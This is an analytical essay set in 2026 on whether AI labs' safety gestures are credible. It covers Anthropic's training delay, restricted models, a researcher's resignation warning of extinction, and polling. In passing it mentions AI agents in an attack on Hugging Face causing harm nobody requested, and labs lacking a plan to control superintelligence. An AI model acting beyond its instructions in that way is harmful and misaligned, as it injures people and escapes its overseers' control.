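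Techtrenches.dev mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay. The company set the original date, announced the new one and will decide when it has made enough progress. The blog also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay. The prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October listed, among the risks to investors, its decision to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Amodei presented the delay as an act of responsibility a month later.

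Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so lying there would have been riskier than lying in an essay, which is why techtrenches.dev accepts that Anthropic did move something. Anthropic also disclosed the delay where it was unlikely to bring good publicity. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's prospectus, and few people read that many pages closely. Mowshowitz thought the document as a whole played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had invented the delay to impress investors, it would presumably have emphasized it more.

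Disclosing the delay gave Anthropic some legal protection, because investors could hardly complain later that it had been hidden. John Coffee, a professor of securities law quoted by Hindustan Times, said that once the regulator had approved a company's disclosures, they limited its liability for securities fraud. A company delayed for an ordinary reason, such as unfinished computer systems, would also have had to consider disclosing the delay, and could have called it a safety measure. The prospectus is therefore better evidence that there was a delay than that safety was the reason for it.

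Outsiders might have been able to check the reason. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, but their published findings were about how fast AI was improving. Future evaluators with similar access could compare the original training schedule with the new one and ask the engineers what had changed.

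Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

Techtrenches.dev also argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 always came close to a product launch or a financing event. The blog's own dates make this less suspicious. Between 12 September and 30 November, it records two model releases, the public prospectus and the listing. Of the 80 days in that period, 69 were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so a warning on a randomly chosen day would have had an 86 per cent chance of falling that close to one.

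### Comparing the costs and benefits

The table gives rough judgements about how much each decision reveals.

| Decision | Who paid | What the company gained | Would an insincere company have done it? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding GPT-2 | Mainly researchers | Publicity | Quite possibly | The smaller versions and students' copies |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Anthropic, and software makers without access | Publicity and a reputation for capable models | For a few weeks, probably; for months, less likely | What the model could do |
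| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A lower risk of lawsuits and another scandal | Probably, if it expected an incident | Whether the model went on sale |
| Not listing in 2026 | Staff and investors who wanted to sell shares | Credit for caution, at a rival's expense | Almost certainly | The date, but not the reason |
| Delaying a training run | Anthropic, and customers waiting for the next model | Good headlines and some legal protection | Possibly, if it was already late | The disclosure, but not the original schedule |

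None of these decisions separates sincere companies from insincere ones as cleanly as Spence's model would require. The restriction of Mythos Preview and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra come closest, because the restriction lasted well beyond the initial publicity and the stated reason for the shelving was embarrassing. OpenAI's decision to delay its listing separates them least, because the company had largely decided to wait before Altman gave safety as the reason.

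### Whether GPT-2 is a fair reason for doubt

Critics who bring up GPT-2 have a reasonable point about the people involved, because Amodei and Clark helped announce it and were still giving warnings at Anthropic in 2026. If they overestimated what people would do with one model, they may have a habit of it.

But GPT-2 was a single case, which should not count for much, and the later warnings rested on a different kind of evidence. OpenAI listed ways people might misuse GPT-2 and then waited to see whether anyone did. Anthropic could point to real flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and a government institute independently tested the model's skills.

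Suppose a listener thinks such warnings are equally likely to be right at any rate from 0 to 100 per cent. She should give the first warning a 50 per cent chance of being right and, if she counts GPT-2 as a false alarm, the next one a 33 per cent chance. Suppose also that a model with dangerous hacking skills has a 60 per cent chance of doing as well as Mythos Preview did in the British test, and a model without them has a 5 per cent chance. The test result should then raise her estimate that Mythos Preview has such skills from 33 to 86 per cent. If she had never heard of GPT-2, her estimate should rise from 50 to 92 per cent. The false alarm therefore lowers her estimate by about 17 percentage points before the test and by less than 7 afterwards.

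The Blaze cited GPT-2 partly to argue that earlier failures should make people demand evidence for new warnings. That demand is fair. Anthropic largely met it for Mythos Preview's hacking skills, but not for the training delay, because nobody outside the company published a test of the risks that the extra six weeks were meant to reduce. A listener who remembers GPT-2 therefore has more reason to stay doubtful about the delay.

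Anthropic's other releases are also evidence that it does not call every new model too dangerous. Techtrenches.dev complains that the company released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. This is a fair criticism of a company that wants the industry to slow down. But these releases also make the restriction of Mythos Preview more informative, because withholding one model would tell the audience nothing if Anthropic withheld every model.

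## AI researchers who resigned to warn, and how the public responded in 2026

A researcher who resigns to warn about AI bears the loss personally, whereas shareholders and customers share the loss when a company delays a model. The researcher also no longer has the company's sales to protect. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026. All three said they were worried about where AI was heading, but they gave up very different things.

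### What each of them gave up

Hinton's research on neural networks underlies modern AI. He told the New York Times that he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He also said that he was 75 and it was time to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger man would have. He probably risked more by saying that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would say just to get attention. He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 years away, and because he had changed his mind, his warning was more informative than one from a lifelong critic.

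Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and, when he left, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Under OpenAI's exit papers, people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo said his were worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and the New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he did not lose them. His refusal is still evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose the shares when he made it.

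Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested. He kept his OpenAI shares. Mills doesn't give a value for either holding.

| | What he gave up | When the public learned of it | Was the loss final? |
|---|---|---|---|
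| Hinton | A job he was old enough to retire from | At once | Yes, but it was small |
| Kokotajlo | Vested shares worth about $1.7 million, as he expected | About a month after he left | No |
| Coxon | Unvested shares of unknown value | The day after he resigned | Probably, because he left before they vested |

Coxon's critics drew the opposite conclusion from his unvested shares. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) concluded that they left him with no money at stake in Anthropic. That overlooks the money he could have had by waiting two months. Suppose 40 per cent of sincerely frightened researchers would leave before their shares vested, but only 10 per cent of those who mainly wanted fame, because the rest would wait to get the money as well. A reader who thought the two motives equally likely should then be 80 per cent sure that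 Coxon was sincere. If his OpenAI shares had already made him rich, the money would have mattered less to him, so the 10 per cent might rise to 30 and the reader should be only 57 per cent sure.

Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes a commentator who claims, based partly on a photograph from a July conference, that Coxon spent less than two months at Anthropic. If the claim is right, the shares Coxon gave up were further from vesting and he misdescribed his own job, but one photograph is weak evidence for such a charge.

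Most of Coxon's first readers could not have taken his sacrifice into account. He resigned on 8 September and told Axios about the shares on the 9th, when his post on X already had more than 115 million views.

### "This is not a marketing stunt"

Coxon wrote that those developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," because he knew many readers would suspect it was one. A marketer would say the same, so the denial alone is weak evidence. It is somewhat more credible because, as he told Mills, he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

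Nobody can measure the chance of extinction, but he also had firsthand knowledge of what his colleagues said at work. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If the fear were a sales pitch, they should have sounded more frightened in public than in private.

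In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon also explained why people who believed this were still building AI. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation, while those at Anthropic understood the risks well but felt they had to get there first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. His account of OpenAI fits awkwardly with his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Perhaps he meant that they would agree with that claim if asked, but had not thought much about the implications.

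His accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later.

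### Support from people who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as its developers intend, soon replied publicly that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

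Hubinger's support was useful mainly because sceptics would suspect him of a different motive from Coxon's. They might think Coxon, who had no reason to promote Anthropic, wanted fame, and that Hubinger, who wasn't launching a new career, wanted to promote the company. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that senior people at Anthropic really hold these fears, and thinks each man is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If their possible reasons for lying are unrelated, the two statements together raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If one publicity campaign produced both, the second statement adds nothing and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

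His admission that Anthropic had no plan was also poor advertising for a company with a reputation for caution. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people nevertheless saw his post either as a communications blunder or as calculated fear marketing before the share sale. It can hardly have been both, and telling future shareholders that the firm doesn't know how to control what it is building would be an odd way to market it.

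The two men's agreement is much weaker evidence about the danger itself. They had worked at the same company, seen similar models and probably read the same arguments, so they could easily share a mistake. The 10 per cent figure is a personal judgement. The newsletter Big Technology calls such estimates guesswork that looks mathematical because it is expressed as a percentage. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory sometimes use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outsiders hear it as they would hear a 10 per cent chance of an aeroplane crashing.

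Hubinger's conduct also did not match his reply, because he kept working at a company that he thought had no plan. Coxon had just avoided that mismatch by saying he was leaving the industry altogether. Stanciuc's explanation is that both men knew the argument that stopping would leave the field to less careful companies, but only Hubinger still found it a good enough reason to stay.

Other insiders had spoken up before Coxon. In July 2026, employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei later echoed in his essays. People who sign a joint letter usually give up less than those who resign, but the letter is harder to attribute to one person's ambition. *Pacing the Frontier* evidently alarmed fewer people than Coxon did. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* observes that AI researchers had given dire warnings for years but had never frightened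 so many people so quickly. Coxon told the newspaper that the reaction surprised him.

### Missing specifics and the rewards of leaving

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complained that Coxon had neither explained how AI would wipe out humanity nor offered evidence that it would. He called the warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that makes a technology sound powerful. Axios took the warnings seriously but also called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

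This is a fair objection to the forecast, and Coxon's resignation cannot answer it, because resigning is evidence only of his sincerity. His defenders can point to public evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face, which Coxon described as a warning shot. The attack showed that AI agents could cause harm that nobody had asked for. Extinction is a far greater harm, and Coxon's thread mostly asserts the steps that would lead to it.

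Jones also argued that technology leaders had raised false alarms before. Some of his examples are relevant, including earlier statements about extinction. Others were optimistic promises by different people, such as Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear within two years, and the failure of that prediction is very weak evidence about Coxon. Jones does think that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, so he disagrees with Coxon more about the scale of the danger than about its existence.

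Big Technology raised the suspicion that speaking out is good for a career, citing podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but did not dismiss the warnings on those grounds. Kokotajlo now heads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, so such careers do exist. But most people who resign never become famous, and Coxon's account on X had almost no following before September. When he decided to leave, he could reasonably have expected much less attention than he got, unless he knew that someone would help him get it.

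### The communications firm

That is why the reports of professional help matter. They began with Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics. On 24 September, it reported on X that DEY., a public relations firm that represents several prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. A forum user copied the post the next day (SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*).

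Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* describes the evidence as two people familiar with the matter and an email in which DEY. tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Also on 9 September, Coxon answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out".

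Coxon later gave the Washington Post a more limited denial, according to RedState. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, but had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. He told Hindustan Times that he had decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Neither he nor DEY. responded to Pirate Wires.

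These accounts can mostly be reconciled if Coxon decided alone and had help with the publicity afterwards. The exception is his answer to Baier, "not at all," which was false if DEY. was already booking interviews with his knowledge. The only reported evidence of planning before the post comes from one unnamed source, who told Pirate Wires that DEY. had booked another AI safety advocate, Nate Soares, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Wilcox (2026) repeated the story as a sign that the warning only looked spontaneous, but the only dated document he could rely on comes from the day after the warning.

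Townhall found other signs of organisation. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, and three well-known advocates, including Kokotajlo, reposted his announcement within fifteen minutes. In 2022 he had also received a $20,000 scholarship for people interested in the long-term future, from a foundation funded by the investor Dustin Moskovitz. Like Amodei's early interest in superintelligence, the scholarship suggests that Coxon's concern was genuine, but also that he was more inclined than most researchers to be alarmed.

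Getting help with publicity is weak evidence of insincerity, because people who believe that everyone may die have good reason to want an audience. A false denial would be more damaging, because it would give listeners less reason to trust him on matters where they have only his word, such as what executives say in private. On that point, though, Hubinger and Marks had supported him under their own names, and Asianet Newsable notes that the report did not challenge his claims about the risk.

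### What Americans told pollsters

Most of the public did not dismiss the danger. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. The firm also polled five other countries, and IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* gives a range of 55 to 65 per cent across all six.

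The polls do not establish that Coxon frightened the country, because they asked different questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll from the previous October in which the figure was 53 per cent. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported 27 per cent in June, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 73 per cent at the end of September.

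| Poll | Date | Sample | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
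| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15 per cent could truthfully tell Public First that the risk is moderate, tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The two polls taken before Coxon resigned differ by 26 percentage points, more than the 10 points between Yahoo/YouGov's result and Public First's. Differences in wording and sampling could therefore explain the whole apparent rise.

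Polls that repeat the same question give a better comparison, and the available ones show little change in opinion. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent thought that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 12 per cent of the time. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Opinion was already gloomy in February and March, when an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens found that 42 per cent expected AI's effect on the country to be negative and 17 per cent expected it to be positive.

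Even a clear rise would not show that Coxon had caused it. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Americans were also hearing about OpenAI's agents. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about a slowdown, but comparing them with everyone else would not isolate the effect of that news, since people who were already worried probably followed it more closely. An experiment could do this better by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning from a chief executive, a serving researcher or one who had resigned, and telling only some of them about the shares he gave up.

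Other polls that autumn asked mainly about the pace of development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent thought the pace was about right (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

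People risk nothing by answering a pollster, so these answers are weak evidence of how worried they are. In the June poll, only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought it was likely to cause extinction but still left it off their list. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People who complain that AI executives don't act on their own warnings may be open to the same criticism, although a voter can do far less about the danger than an executive.

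Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of AI, thought the polls showed an ordinary technology panic, with much fear of the future and little harm so far. He pointed out that in five of the six countries, at least a third of people rarely or never used AI. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the fear, but the researchers who first raised the alarm use AI all day.

### Sincere but not trusted

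Public First also asked whether people who warn that AI could kill everyone believe it or are marketing their products. About half of Americans chose belief and 26 per cent chose marketing, and respondents in all six countries leaned towards belief. They had to choose between the two, though a speaker can have both motives. The Express Tribune describes the question as being about AI leaders, whereas Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* says it was about laboratory staff. The difference matters because people may well trust an employee more than his boss.

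People can believe that someone is sincere without trusting them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot. If the two polls describe the same public, at least 24 per cent of Americans think the warnings are sincere but do not trust these leaders, because the half who think the warnings are sincere and the 74 per cent who distrust the leaders must overlap by at least that much. By the same arithmetic, at least 47 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents were worried about human survival and distrusted these leaders.

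Belief in a danger can rise while trust in the speaker falls, but a simpler explanation here is that people who think AI companies are careless have more reason to fear what those companies build, whatever the companies say about it. Passengers who distrust a shipowner are less likely to believe his warning about someone else's ship, but their distrust may make them more afraid when he warns them about his own, because he is responsible for keeping it afloat.

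Politics affected responses less than one might expect. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 per cent of Donald Trump's voters. Digi24 reports that Trump's voters were more likely to call the warnings marketing. They were also almost evenly divided, with 44 per cent favouring a pause and 40 per cent favouring continued development, while Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58 per cent to 28.

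### The president, Congress and investors

President Trump was more dismissive of the warnings than most of his voters. He called them a hoax, according to Digi24, and said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. His argument for continuing, quoted by Asianet Newsable, was that "whoever wins AI wins", which is a reason to accept some danger but does not make the danger less likely. China's government also dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

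Trump could reasonably doubt a forecast that even sympathetic journalists found impossible to check. But by calling it a "hoax," he accused the speakers of deceiving people, not just of being wrong, and the evidence that they were sincere was much better than the evidence for extinction. Axios's reporters had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them increasingly frightened. Hinton had given his warning more than three years earlier, after leaving the industry.

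Members of Congress reacted differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that within two days of the resignation several Democrats had called for new rules, as one would expect. More surprisingly, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that if the people developing the technology were being clear about it, Europe should be too.

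Investors, who had the most money at stake, showed the least alarm. Big Technology predicted that the warnings might slow the momentum of OpenAI's and Anthropic's listings. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* credited Coxon in its headline with postponing OpenAI's listing, though it allowed that he might only have prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned. Anthropic, which had employed Coxon and still employed Hubinger, completed the largest share sale in history ten weeks later.

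Investors could believe the warnings and still buy shares in Anthropic. If everyone dies, those shares will be worthless, but so will all other shares and cash. An investor who agrees with Hubinger that there is more than a one in ten chance of this therefore has no reason to prefer another company's shares. The warnings should lower Anthropic's share price only if they make costly rules, lawsuits or lost customers more likely. Buyers in November may have believed everything Coxon wrote but doubted that any government would act on it.
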